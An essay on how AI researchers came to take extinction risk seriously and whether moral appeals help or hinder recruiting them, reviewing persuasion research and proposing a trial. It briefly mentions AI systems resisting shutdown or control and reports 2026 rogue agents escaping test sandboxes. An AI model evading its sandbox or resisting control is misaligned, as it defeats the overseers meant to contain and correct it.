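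The letter contains hardly any blame. It places a duty on an institution, although Green told fellow mathematicians that "we should make this point loudly". Nobody asked the signers to change field, so we can infer little from their signatures about how they would answer the email to Haddad. The best-documented consequence is a conference on 29 October that Green convened with his Oxford colleague Jon Keating. About 300 people filled the Society's London headquarters and another 700 took part online. They discussed a constructive way forward and recent developments in number theory. Luckhurst doubts that the signers had a conference in mind when they asked for an emergency.

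### Evidence, and what came before it

One reading of these cases is that evidence changed people's beliefs and morality merely gave them a motive to act. The timing supports it.

| Researcher | Had met the argument by | Changed course | AI progress shortly before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aaronson | About 2005 | 2022 | GPT-3 and DALL-E 2 |
| Hinton | 2015 | 2023 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
| Bengio | 2019 | 2023 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
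| Gowers | January 2025 | September 2026 | Solutions to open mathematical problems |

The delays range from under two years to about seventeen, yet each man changed his mind soon after AI had made striking progress, usually on something he understood well. If hearing the argument had been enough, they would probably have changed their minds at more scattered times, and mostly earlier. The letter to Nurse fits this pattern. Hundreds of mathematicians signed it within weeks of AI reaching the frontier of their subject, and advocates are unlikely to have spent years preparing most of them.

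The other reading is that earlier arguments prepared these researchers to change their minds. Someone who has never heard why a very capable AI might resist control may look at GPT-4 and see only a useful product. Bengio already knew Russell's reasoning when he shortened his forecast, and Hinton already doubted that people could control something smarter than themselves. The timing fits this reading too, because if a person needs both an argument and evidence, and hears the argument first, the change of mind will always seem to follow the evidence.

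Yann LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, complicates both readings. In 2019 he and Russell argued publicly and at length on Facebook about whether AI systems would try to avoid shutdown, and Bengio joined in. By 2023 LeCun had also seen ChatGPT and GPT-4, but he dismissed the fear of extinction, partly because he thought such language models would never lead to human-level intelligence. He and Bengio had heard the same argument and seen the same systems, yet they came to opposite conclusions. They disagreed mainly about what the evidence showed, which favours the first reading, but the evidence alone clearly didn't settle the question.

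If earlier arguments prepared these men to change their minds, as the second reading holds, it matters what kind of arguments they were. Russell gave Bengio an account of how people might lose control of AI, which, in the language of the email to Haddad, is mostly a statement of stakes with reasons. Bostrom came closest to a claim of duty when he asked Hinton why he was doing the research. Hinton conceded the point but changed nothing. None of these men says that an earlier accusation or a demand to change field prepared him. That may be because such appeals achieved nothing, or because people don't like to remember being told off. Testing these explanations would require comparing researchers who had heard moral appeals with similar researchers who had heard only the technical argument, to see which group responded sooner to the same AI results. Nobody appears to have done this.

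Moral concern explains what these researchers did after they changed their minds better than it explains the change itself. A forecast of 5 to 20 years isn't in itself a reason to leave Google or start an institute, and many people at frontier AI companies share such forecasts and keep building. Bengio's feelings for his grandchild help explain why he did more than revise his forecast, but not why he turned to technical research while Hinton turned to public warnings. Age and talent had as much to do with that difference as moral concern did.

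Both readings overlook that moral implications can delay a change of mind. Bengio looked away partly because the conclusion threatened his sense of having done good, and Gowers because he foresaw what he would owe his grandson. No recruiter was making demands of them at the time. They worked out the duty or the blame for themselves and avoided the evidence that would have confirmed it. If the email to Haddad opens with what she must do if the argument is right, it gives her the same reason to avoid checking the argument.

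## When moral appeals put researchers off

Professor Haddad might delete the safety researcher's email for three different reasons. She might think the chance of AI killing everyone is far below one in ten, and then no rewording would help. She might resent the words "and you know it", and might have considered a politer email. Or she might suspect that the sender mainly wants staff, money or attention, and would have taken the same words more seriously from someone else. Only in the second case did the manner of the appeal put her off, but people who give one of these reasons often give the others too.

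When a researcher objects to a moral appeal, it is hard to tell whether they dislike the tone or doubt the forecast, because the right tone depends on the facts. Shouting "fire" is appropriate when the theatre is burning. A researcher who finds the forecast absurd will probably find the alarm absurd too, and may complain about whichever bothers them more. It helps to check whether the same person objects to moral urgency about dangers they do believe in.

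Most researchers who have complained publicly were reacting to open letters, interviews and speeches. Nobody had asked them to change fields, so their complaints are only indirect evidence about how Haddad would react to the email.

### Suspicion in universities

Naomi Saphra came closest to complaining about recruiting when she told Transformer that academics had viewed the field much as people view "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". She was describing a general attitude towards researchers who focus on existential risk, so we can't tell how many academics held it or how many had ever met a recruiter.

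The way researchers were recruited was probably not the only thing that put them off. Many alignment researchers publish on LessWrong, an online forum that has also hosted unsubstantiated claims about how AI systems will reason. David Krueger wrote there that such claims lead some established academics to place its users at the peak of "mount stupid", a joke about beginners who are confident because they know so little. Those academics objected to the quality of the claims, so a gentler tone would not have changed their minds.

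Krueger also asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. They tended to answer that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy. Researchers in natural language processing similarly complain that newcomers who study the inner workings of models ignore mainstream venues and so reinvent existing methods. A scientist could reasonably resent it when people who don't read her research ask her to change her life's work.

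Now that the subject is popular, Saphra says, "Academia is not hurting for students." Many of the newcomers are students who had never formed an opinion, so their arrival doesn't show that the academics who were once suspicious have changed their minds. In a 2024 paper, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked about why academics were taking up one popular kind of safety research: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." The subject's popularity also doesn't show that recruiters have become more persuasive.

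### Joelle Pineau on infinite costs

In June 2023 Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice president of AI research, called the conversation about extinction "unhinged". She said that discussing risk rationally means multiplying the probability of an outcome by its cost. People who worry about extinction, she argued, "have essentially put an infinite cost on that outcome", which makes it impossible to discuss any other outcome rationally (Heikkilä, 2023, *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*).

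She is right about the mathematics. If extinction is an infinite harm, then a 10% chance of it has an infinite expected harm, and so does a 5% chance, so the calculation can't even show that halving the risk would be an improvement. Any finite harm, such as an algorithm wrongly denying a million people a loan, is negligible by comparison.

But people who fear extinction don't have to reason this way. If they count only the 8 billion people alive today, a project that lowers the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point saves 80,000 expected lives, so a vaccine programme that is sure to save 100,000 would be better. People who also count trillions of possible future people will favour reducing extinction risk in nearly every comparison, and Pineau's complaint is roughly right about them, even though the number of lives they count is finite. The complaint also applies to Yoshua Bengio's claim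 in his 2026 letter that no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable.

Bengio offers a more moderate defence in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, arguing that humility and decision theory lead to the precautionary principle when the future is this uncertain. He also asks how vividly decision-makers imagine what a catastrophe would mean. Pineau could accept the call for humility and still reply that vividly picturing everyone dying makes it hard to talk about anything else.

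Pineau had all three kinds of reason for objecting. She agreed with her colleague Yann LeCun that fears of an AI takeover were ridiculous, she disliked how the other side reasoned, and she and LeCun both thought that people who talked about doom wanted to influence technology laws. Heikkilä points out that Meta had an interest too, because it was behind its competitors and was counting on openly released models to catch up. Still, Pineau's point about infinite costs doesn't depend on any of this, since she could have made it even if she had put the risk at 5%.

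Pineau left Meta in 2025, and her remark is too old to be evidence of what she thinks today. The rogue agents and mathematical results of 2026 are evidence about how likely a catastrophe is, so they don't address an objection to how people measure the harm it would do.

Pineau also said that talk of extinction "takes the oxygen out of the room", and other researchers share this worry. Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Guillaume Lajoie argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that a focus on extinction may prevent people from addressing the dangers AI poses to society now. Richards is at Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, and Lajoie teaches at Bengio's university, so both have had plenty of chances to hear the opposing view.

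Whether talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's present harms is partly a factual question, and Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested it in survey experiments published in 2025. Among more than 10,000 people in the US and Britain, reading about existential risk increased worry about catastrophe without reducing worry about present harms. But funders with fixed budgets have to choose between the two, even if members of the public can easily worry about both.

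### Kyunghyun Cho on heroic scientists

Kyunghyun Cho, a New York University professor known for his early work on machine translation, objected more to how the appeals used famous names. Cho, whom Bengio once supervised, told VentureBeat in 2023 that he had immense respect for Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. But he said that thousands of researchers had built machine learning together over decades, and that the open letters always put those two at the top, as if AI were the work of a few heroes whose fears deserved special weight.

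He was talking about documents such as the statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, had released that spring. It was 22 words long and said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told Heaven (2023), in *The Reason Extinction Risk Has Become AI's Biggest Meme*, that the signers chose the word "extinction" so that nobody could mistake what they meant. The statement blamed nobody and told no individual scientist what to do. It was much more restrained than the email to Haddad, but Cho still disliked it because of how its supporters used fame.

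Cho also distrusted the movement behind the letters. He said he wasn't a fan of effective altruism and that too many people in Silicon Valley had a "savior complex", wanting to rescue everyone from a doom that only they could see. He still agreed that rogue AI could be dangerous, and thought it would be ridiculous to write a letter promising that it would never happen. He said people can reasonably differ about how likely each future is and how bad it would be, because these judgments are partly subjective, but he rejected the idea that AI will either kill us all or cure everything.

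Cho did not object to urgency in general, but he wanted people to direct it at problems like the military use of AI, which he said was already happening. He read the whole transcript of a US Senate hearing on AI and felt sad that nobody had proposed anything about AI's immediate harms and benefits. When a senator raised military use, Sam Altman of OpenAI had no proposal for regulating it.

Cho described a different way of influencing younger researchers. He tried to show students what he worked on and what he thought could bring small, tangible benefits, such as designing drugs. He didn't usually tell people how risky he thought AI was because, he said, "My authority is not well-calibrated." This approach is close to recruiting through research, and it respects students' judgment on a question where their professor may know little more than they do. It would be harder to defend if Cho came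 to believe that the students were in serious danger, since they would want to know.

Haddad's interview is more than three years old, so it is weak evidence of what he thinks about AI risk now. His complaint about heroes doesn't depend on the forecast, but not every scientist shares it. Tim Gowers agreed to advise an AI safety institute when his fellow Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman asked. An eminent name can attract one scientist and irritate another, and a recruiter may not know in advance how Haddad would react.

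Margaret Mitchell, who used to help lead Google's AI ethics team, had a more personal reason to distrust Hinton. When he left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, Fortune (2023) reported that she was upset he hadn't spoken out during his decade of influence there, especially after Google forced out Timnit Gebru, who had studied the harms of large language models. Google later forced Mitchell out too. She said Hinton was skipping over discrimination and hate speech "to worry about something farther off".

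Many people now think the danger is much closer than it looked in 2023, but that wouldn't answer her complaint about Hinton's silence. She was making a moral appeal herself, and assigning blame, so she can hardly have objected to moral language in general.

### Yann LeCun's replies to Hinton and Bengio

In the autumn of 2023 LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote a post to Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell. According to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, he told them that their "fear-mongering" gave ammunition to corporate lobbyists. In a passage that Futurism quotes, he also accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of trying to capture their industry's regulators.

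LeCun also took the warnings as an insult. He argued that people build AI and are able to build it well, so a call to regulate research implies that they are incompetent, reckless, self-destructive or evil. Hinton, Bengio and Russell might reply that good people can make dangerous things under competitive pressure. But if LeCun heard blame in a call for regulation, Haddad could hear it in an email that contains only the sentence about stakes.

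LeCun's dislike of the tone doesn't explain why he disagreed, though. He had already told the three men that he found their doomsday scenarios preposterous. He also used emotional language himself, writing that the prospect of a few companies controlling AI "is what keeps me up at night". That same autumn, as VentureBeat reported, Bengio wrote in a newspaper that the major risks from AI were "keeping me up at night".

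Distrust doesn't explain why LeCun rejected Hinton and Bengio's views either. When Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI lab, accused big technology companies of lying about the risks, LeCun said he hadn't used that word. He thought some of the leaders were "genuinely worried about existential risk" but wrong, and that a superiority complex led them to trust only themselves with AI. He also posted a photograph of himself with Hinton and Bengio, with a caption saying that people can disagree about important things and remain good friends.

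In response, Bengio told Business Insider that LeCun "doesn't know — nobody knows", and he thought it dangerous to dismiss the threat without strong evidence that it couldn't happen.

LeCun has since left Meta to found AMI Labs, and his view has hardly changed. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he told Fortune on 1 October 2026 that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction. According to *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026), he blamed the recent incidents with rogue agents on leaky sandboxes, the sealed environments in which companies test AI, and called effective altruism "super toxic". Better sandboxes might well have stopped these agents, which did get out, but people who fear a takeover worry about systems that search for ways out.

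The mathematical results may have changed one detail of LeCun's position. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that at the VivaTech conference in Paris earlier in the year, he described language models as a way of spreading knowledge rather than generating it. By 12 October he was making exceptions for mathematics and software development, saying in Seoul that in other fields today's AI mostly reproduces what people already know (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He still called an AI takeover science fiction, because he expects AI to improve gradually, one field at a time.

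The Decoder argued in 2023 that LeCun's opinions were probably his own and not Meta's, because a researcher of his standing could choose his employer. He kept the same opinions after he left Meta, which supports this. But he now has an interest in the question, because AMI Labs is working on an alternative to language models and stands to gain if people believe that language models will never reach human-level intelligence.

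### When the speaker has something to gain

Even researchers who have never worked for Meta commonly distrust companies that warn about their own products. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, told Heaven that leading companies need people to believe they are about to build human-level AI, and that frightening people about your work is a good way to convince them of its power. That incentive is a good reason to check what a company says about its own models, but a much weaker reason to doubt someone like Hinton, who gave up a job at Google to speak freely.

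Ng's remarks suggest that a researcher can become more open-minded about AI risk and still distrust warnings about it. In 2015 he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, a conversation about the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, he described talk of doom as "another type of hype". By June he was telling Heaven that he was keeping an open mind because rapid progress had led scientists to rethink the risks, though he still struggled to see how AI could cause extinction. In October he wrote that his greatest fear was that "overhyped risks" would help lobbyists pass laws that crush open-source AI.

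Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, shows that someone can reject a warning without distrusting the person who gives it. Jacob Coxon's resignation post, which accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, had more than 110 million views within days (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus called end-of-the-world scenarios absurd and said the constant focus on them had made the situation worse. But he defended Coxon against false stories about his career and politics, and liked that the post revealed what people inside OpenAI and Anthropic were thinking. Coxon did not convince Marcus about extinction but kept his goodwill, which a recruiter can build on later.

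### Pressure on students

Students have more to lose than Cho or LeCun if they refuse. Suppose Haddad's first-year student joins a campus AI safety group. The organizers run the reading group, choose who goes on the weekend retreat and know the people who hire. If she notices that the members who get invited are the ones who have become very worried about extinction, she may start to sound worried too, even if nobody threatens her.

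Dave Banerjee resigned as president of Columbia University's effective altruism group and explained why in a 2023 essay, "University EA Groups Need Fixing", one of the better-known criticisms of student recruiting. He criticized the way people in such groups reason and argued that retreats can be manipulative. He had seen the methods from the inside, so his account is more informative than an outsider's impression. But he was writing about groups for which AI is one cause among several, and an organizer can't speak for the students who came once and never returned.

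The three explanations are especially hard to tell apart for those students. One who stops coming may have found the arguments weak, the atmosphere oppressive or the organizers too focused on recruitment numbers, or may have had an unrelated reason, such as an exam. A student who felt pressured but joined anyway is even harder to notice, because the group will count her as a success.

### When an appeal loses more people than it wins

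None of these cases proves that a moral appeal backfired, because none includes a comparison with another appeal. Suppose 100 researchers hear a moral appeal, and four more of them join AI safety than would have after a neutral talk. Suppose the appeal also puts off some of the others, each of whom had a 20% chance of joining later and now has none. Each person put off reduces the expected number of recruits by 0.2. Putting off 20 people therefore cancels the gain (20 × 0.2 = 4), and putting off more than 20 results in a net loss of recruits.

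A moral appeal breaks even when the number of researchers it puts off equals the number of extra recruits divided by the drop in each discouraged researcher's chance of joining. This break-even number changes a lot with the assumptions.

| What changes in the example | People the appeal can put off before it loses on balance |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 20 |
| Each had only a 5% chance of joining later | 80 |
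| The appeal halves their chance to 10% instead of ending it | 40 |
| A recruit who joins later does half as much good | 40 |
| Each also puts off one colleague outside the audience who had the same chance | 10 |

A recruiter who expects a catastrophe within a year or two can accept many more refusals, because scientists who might otherwise have joined in five years would probably have come too late to help. One who thinks the field has decades should be more careful not to put people off. Scientists who refuse at first can also change their minds. Scott Aaronson kept his distance from the movement for about fifteen years before joining.

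By this measure, the reactions of famous sceptics are weak evidence of how much harm moral appeals do. LeCun was very unlikely to become an alignment researcher, so annoying him did the field little direct harm, though he may have influenced his students and readers. The field loses more when people who were mildly interested find the appeal unpleasant and go back to their work. These losses are hard to observe because those people have no reason to discuss them publicly.

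Converts, by contrast, are easy to count because they apply for programmes, take jobs and write essays about how they changed their minds. Arkose, the non-profit that offered calls to machine learning researchers, got a response from 2.3% of the people it wrote to. Its results don't cover the other 97.7%, most of whom were probably busy or never read the email. Nobody knows how many of them became warier of the next one. In the example of the 100 researchers, an organizer who counted only sign-ups would see four extra recruits and conclude that the moral appeal was better, even if it had put off 50 people.

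A proper test would randomly assign researchers to the two talks and follow everyone, including those who walked out. Suppose 20 in every 100 eventually join after the neutral talk and 18 after the moral appeal, which would happen if the appeal recruited four people immediately and put off 30. To be reasonably sure of detecting that difference, the organizers would need about 6,000 researchers for each talk and several years of records.

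A smaller test could measure whether people are still willing to listen. A few months after the talks, an organization with no visible connection to the speakers could invite everyone to a workshop on AI safety and compare how many from each group accept. If the moral appeal put off 30 people in 100, the difference should be visible even with a few hundred researchers. Accepting an invitation is a much smaller step than changing field, but the comparison would detect at least some of the people who had been put off.

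## What experiments on fear, guilt and duty have found

Nobody appears to have run either of those tests on AI researchers. But psychologists have for decades tested messages that frighten other people, make them feel guilty or tell them what to do, and economists have done something similar with job adverts. Hardly any of their subjects were experts who could check what they read, and very few were deciding whether to leave a field they had worked in for twenty years.

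### Fear

The largest review of frightening messages found that they usually work, though not very strongly. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined experiments on 248 groups totalling 27,372 people. Each experiment compared a message that depicted a lot of danger with a milder message or none. The more frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the message's recommendation by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. This means the middle person in the frightened group was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect.

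Tannenbaum and colleagues also looked for conditions under which fear backfires and found none, which counts against the claim that scaring people never works. But these experiments were very different from the email to Professor Haddad. About four fifths of the groups read about health, more than half consisted of university students, and most answered the researchers' questions on the day they saw the message.

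In the 21 groups that allowed a fair comparison, very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest gain or loss. Once Haddad has read that AI could kill everyone, a vivid description of how it might happen may add little.

Messages worked better when they assured readers that they could take the recommended action or that it would work. These messages had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those that gave neither assurance. A vaccination leaflet can honestly give both. The safety researcher can tell Haddad that she has the right skills, but nobody can promise her that alignment research will prevent extinction. He could make a smaller claim, for example by showing her what someone from her field found out after switching.

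Some psychologists think fear has no effect without such assurances. For *Threatening communication* (2013), Peters, Ruiter and Kok accepted only experiments that varied the threat and the assurances separately and measured what people did. They found six. In those, a threat changed behaviour only when people believed they could do something effective about it. Six experiments are too few to settle the dispute, but they measured behaviour, which is what a recruiter cares about. Evidence on behaviour is scarce elsewhere too. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles, only one of which measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

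Two of Tannenbaum and colleagues' other results suggest that it is hard to frighten people into changing careers. Fear had about twice as much effect on one-off acts, such as getting a vaccination, as on things people have to keep doing, such as exercising. Signing an open letter is a one-off act, but moving a research group onto alignment takes years of effort. The second result comes from 18 groups who saw messages that mentioned death and asked them to give up something that supported their self-esteem, such as tanning or a style of driving they were proud of. The average effect was −0.11, which is too close to zero to show that the messages backfired, and these groups did not differ reliably from the rest. Still, Haddad's case is closer to these than to a vaccination campaign, because she is proud of her work on efficient training.

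### Guilt and being told what to do

Appeals to guilt have worked less well than appeals to fear. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *When guilt works*, combined 26 studies with 7,512 participants and found that guilt messages had an average effect of 0.19 standard deviations. That average includes the effect on how guilty people felt, which was the largest effect. The effect on behaviour was 0.16 standard deviations.

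Messages that only described someone's suffering had an average effect of 0.36, compared with 0.08 for messages that held the reader responsible for it. The email's sentence about stakes is roughly the first kind of message, and its sentence about blame is roughly the second. The two kinds were tested in different studies, which also differed in other ways. When Peng and colleagues adjusted for some of those differences, the gap stayed about as large but was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that people may accept that they caused a harm but reject the blame by justifying what they did. Haddad could easily do this, since cheaper training also helps hospitals and poorer universities.

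Three studies made people feel guilty without suggesting any way to make amends, and their average effect was −0.20. This is the closest the research on guilt comes to showing a backfire, but three studies are very few. Only one study measured the effect more than a week later, and it found essentially none. A recruiter who wants Haddad to feel guilty enough to rewrite her next grant application needs the guilt to last longer than a week.

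Psychologists also explain resistance to orders by reactance, which is the resistance people show when they feel someone is threatening their freedom to choose. Experimenters test for it by comparing controlling phrases like "you must" with milder ones like "you could" or "consider". *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combines 33 studies and finds that the controlling phrases made people angrier and more critical, with a correlation of about 0.2. Angrier readers were in turn less persuaded, with a correlation of −0.23. Multiplying the two correlations suggests that controlling language, by making people angry, reduces persuasion by about a tenth of a standard deviation. This small effect may be smaller still, since some readers were probably angry because they already disagreed.

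People showed as much reactance when the message described what they stood to lose as when it described what they stood to gain. So people seem to resist being told what to do more than they resist bad news. On this evidence, Haddad should resist "one in ten" less than "you ought to", and should resist "tell me by Friday" most.

The messages used in experiments can be cruder than anything a sensible recruiter would write. *Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance* criticizes an earlier experiment on organ donation for using a message that began "Stop the denial!" and went on to say what a reasonable person would do. The email's "and you know it" is almost as crude, but a polite "I think you should consider it" is much milder than the messages most of these experiments tested.

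It is also unclear whether results about people's own health apply to a duty towards others. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 35 studies of reactance with 10,658 participants and found results broadly consistent with the theory. But the review left out studies about helping other people, according to PsyPost's *forceful language makes people resist health advice*. A smoker can answer a bossy leaflet by saying that it's his own life, but Haddad can't say that if her work endangers everyone. She may therefore find a demand harder to dismiss, or she may resent it more because it accuses her of something worse.

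### What climate messages changed

Climate change is a closer comparison than smoking, because each person's contribution is tiny and the harm falls mostly on others. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 messages or exercises, or to a control group that read a passage of literature. Participants then reported their beliefs about climate change, their support for climate policies and whether they would share a climate fact on social media. They could also do up to eight pages of a tedious number-checking task, and the team planted a tree for each page completed.

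Of the eleven messages tested, the one designed to arouse negative emotions increased sharing the most, by 12.1%. But it also appeared to reduce effort, measured by the number of trees people planted, compared with reading a page of fiction.

The exercises that seemed to reduce tree planting also took the longest, so people may simply have run out of patience with the survey. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time people had spent, some exercises still appeared to reduce planting, but five others now seemed to increase it, whereas none of the eleven had done so before the adjustment. People's prior views also mattered. Anthropocene's *the first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) reports that the gloomy message lowered support for climate policy among sceptics.

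Critics of alarming messages often cite an older and much smaller study, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011). Kloor's *Climate of Fear* describes one of its experiments, in which undergraduates read an article that gave the same facts about global warming but ended with either disastrous consequences or possible solutions. Among students who strongly believed that the world is just, the disastrous ending increased scepticism about climate change and the ending with solutions reduced it. Feinberg and Willer suggested that a hopeless future threatened these students' belief in a fair world, so they doubted the evidence rather than give up that belief.

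The result gives limited support to the claim that alarm backfires, because it applied only to people with that belief, and only when the message offered no solution. Ten years later, a team that included Feinberg called the original studies too small to give reliable answers and proposed repeating them with 6,860 people (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021, *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*).

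The evidence that appeals to fear about climate change work is also fragile. Skurka, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2018) found in *Pathways of Influence in Emotional Appeals* that a threatening message made young adults see more risk and feel more inclined towards activism. Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults* with the same materials and a similar sample, and found neither effect.

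Recruiters often tell scientists that other experts are worried. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* gives some idea of how well this works. Telling 10,527 people how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change corrected their misperceptions of that agreement. It strengthened their own beliefs only slightly and did not directly increase their support for public action. Adding that scientists also agree climate change is a crisis made no difference.

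More recent work again favours telling people what they can achieve. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 ways of encouraging climate advocacy among 31,324 Americans. The most consistently effective one stressed what people can accomplish together and how good it feels to take part.

### Job adverts that stress service or career

Asking someone to apply for a job is closer to recruiting scientists than asking them to share a fact is. For a study by Elizabeth Linos (2018), the police department in Chattanooga, Tennessee, posted cards to thousands of residents inviting them to apply. Some cards stressed serving the community, and others stressed the challenge of the job or the long-term career. The service cards did not attract additional applicants. The challenge and career cards roughly tripled the application rate, worked especially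 well on women and people of colour, and brought no visible drop in the quality of applicants.

Everybody already knows that police officers serve the public, so people may have learned nothing new from the service cards. Researchers who have followed the AI safety debate would probably learn little from a similar message, since they already know what the field is for. But the stakes would be new to a mathematician who has never heard the argument.

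Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera and colleagues (2020) tested whether career adverts attract less morally motivated people when Zambia's government was hiring for a new kind of community health worker. Posters in some districts stressed service to the community, and posters in others stressed the chance of a career. The career posters did attract applicants who cared less about helping others, on average. But the selection panels hired the most able applicants, and those hired through the career posters cared just as much as those hired through the service posters. The career-poster hires also visited 29% more households, and child malnutrition in their districts fell by about 25% compared with the districts that had used the service posters.

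Erika Deserranno (2019) studied a charity's recruitment of village health promoters in Uganda. When she led people to expect higher earnings, more of them applied, but some of the most socially motivated did not, because they took the pay as a sign that the job did less good. The most socially motivated promoters tended to stay longest and perform best.

The selection panels in Zambia could probably recognize a good candidate for a health post, and a health worker's results show up within months. Funders of alignment research are less sure what good work looks like, so it is riskier for them to attract everyone and rely on selection. Neither experiment involved people with an established career to give up.

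### How much it takes to move a scientist

"The Elasticity of Science" (2020), by the economist Kyle Myers, found that it took a substantial amount of money to get scientists to change direction even slightly. Myers studied calls from the US National Institutes of Health for research on particular subjects. He used the text of scientists' earlier work to measure how far each of them was from the subject of a call, then estimated how much extra funding it took to attract those who were further away. He analysed grant records rather than running an experiment, and his estimate covers everything that keeps scientists on their current topics, including equipment, expertise and reputation.

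If Haddad is like these scientists, a well-written email of any kind will rarely persuade her unless it comes with funding. Myers didn't study whether scientists need less funding when they believe in the work. A scientist who thinks it might save her children could accept a smaller grant, so a moral appeal might have a large effect that no experiment on leaflets would detect. Myers did find that the scientists who pursued the targeted grants tended to be more productive, which may have made up for the extra cost.

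In a field experiment, Yan Chen and colleagues (2023) invited academic economists by email to comment on Wikipedia articles in their area, and varied what the email said. Economists were about 13% more likely to express interest if the email mentioned that the article would probably cite their work. Commenting takes an afternoon, so this is weak evidence about what persuades people to change fields, but it suggests that experts with public-spirited reasons to help still respond to a personal benefit.

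### Arguments about AI risk

The few experiments on AI risk have mostly measured opinion. Hoes and Gilardi, for example, studied the public, and Field studied people with machine learning experience.

The most puzzling result came from an informal survey of about 570 Americans, conducted in four rounds and described in Katja Grace's *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (2024). Each person estimated the chance that advanced AI would make humanity extinct or largely powerless, read one of eleven texts (ten arguments and a control), and estimated the chance again. In the first round, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. Many of those who lowered it said they had found the argument fairly compelling.

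Grace now thinks this was because each argument had counterarguments listed beneath it. When she and her collaborator Nathan Young removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly overall. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it, and the average rose by about 1.3%. People also changed their answers more when they used a slider, which makes it hard to enter the same number twice, so some of the movement was noise.

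Including the best objection, which some people think respect requires, may make a recruiter less persuasive. The effect may depend on how the recruiter handles the objection. In a 1999 meta-analysis, Daniel O'Keefe found that messages that raised and answered an opposing argument were more persuasive than one-sided messages, while messages that only mentioned one were generally less persuasive. The safety researcher can answer some objections, but if his biggest doubt is whether university groups can help at all, he may have no good answer. He should still tell Haddad about that doubt, and if she then decides not to join, that may be the right decision.

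### When the audience can check

A 1981 experiment gives some reason to expect experts to react differently. Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman told 145 students about a proposal for a difficult final exam. Some students believed it might affect them the next year, while others believed it would start ten years later. Those who thought it might affect them responded mainly to the strength of the arguments. The others responded more to how expert the source seemed. Haddad has a personal stake in the question and the training to examine it, so the quality of the recruiter's reasoning should matter more to her than it did to most people in the experiments on fear.

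That makes the average effect of fear a poor predictor of how she will respond. She may respond more strongly than average, because a strong argument that she has tested herself could change her mind permanently, or less strongly, because one naive extrapolation might lead her to dismiss the rest of the email. Someone with a lot invested in a conclusion can also use her expertise to find faults in the arguments against it, as Yoshua Bengio says he did for years.

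The advice that best applies to recruiting scientists is to pair a danger with something the listener can do about it, because experiments on fear, guilt and climate change support it. The results on blame and orders are also consistent, but the effects are small and the participants differed from the scientists being recruited. None of the research shows that stating the stakes honestly discourages scientists, or that telling them they have a duty recruits them.

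### A trial that would answer the question

A direct test would send otherwise identical emails to machine learning researchers who have never worked on safety.

| Version | What the email contains |
| --- | --- |
| Problem | The question about small models, an offer of funding, and a line saying that the sender's organization works to prevent catastrophes from AI |
| Problem and stakes | The same, plus "I think there is at least a one in ten chance that AI kills everyone within ten years." |
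| Problem, stakes and duty | The same again, plus "You have the skills to help prevent that, and I think you ought to." |

Comparing the last two versions would isolate the effect of claiming a duty. The line about the organization's purpose makes the first two versions more alike than is ideal for a comparison, but without it the first email might mislead people about what they were joining. The sender would have to believe every sentence, which rules out testing "and you know it" on strangers or inventing deadlines. Half the emails in each version could also include the sender's most serious doubt, which would show whether Grace's result holds for experts.

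Colleagues compare emails, so the organizers should give everyone in a research group the same version. Suppose 2 in 100 researchers who get the second version publish alignment research within three years, and the claim of duty raises that to 3. To be reasonably sure of detecting the difference, the organizers would need about 3,800 people for each version, or perhaps 4,600 because members of a group tend to act alike. They would have to send nearly 14,000 emails across the three versions. That sample would also be more than enough to detect a fall from 2 to 1.

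Researchers publish their work, so the organizers could follow everyone, including those who deleted the email. Judges who didn't know which version of the email each researcher had received would decide whether each later paper was about alignment and whether it was good. Some researchers would relabel their old work as safety, as Marius Hobbhahn found. The organizers could catch much of this by comparing the text of new and earlier papers, as Myers did.

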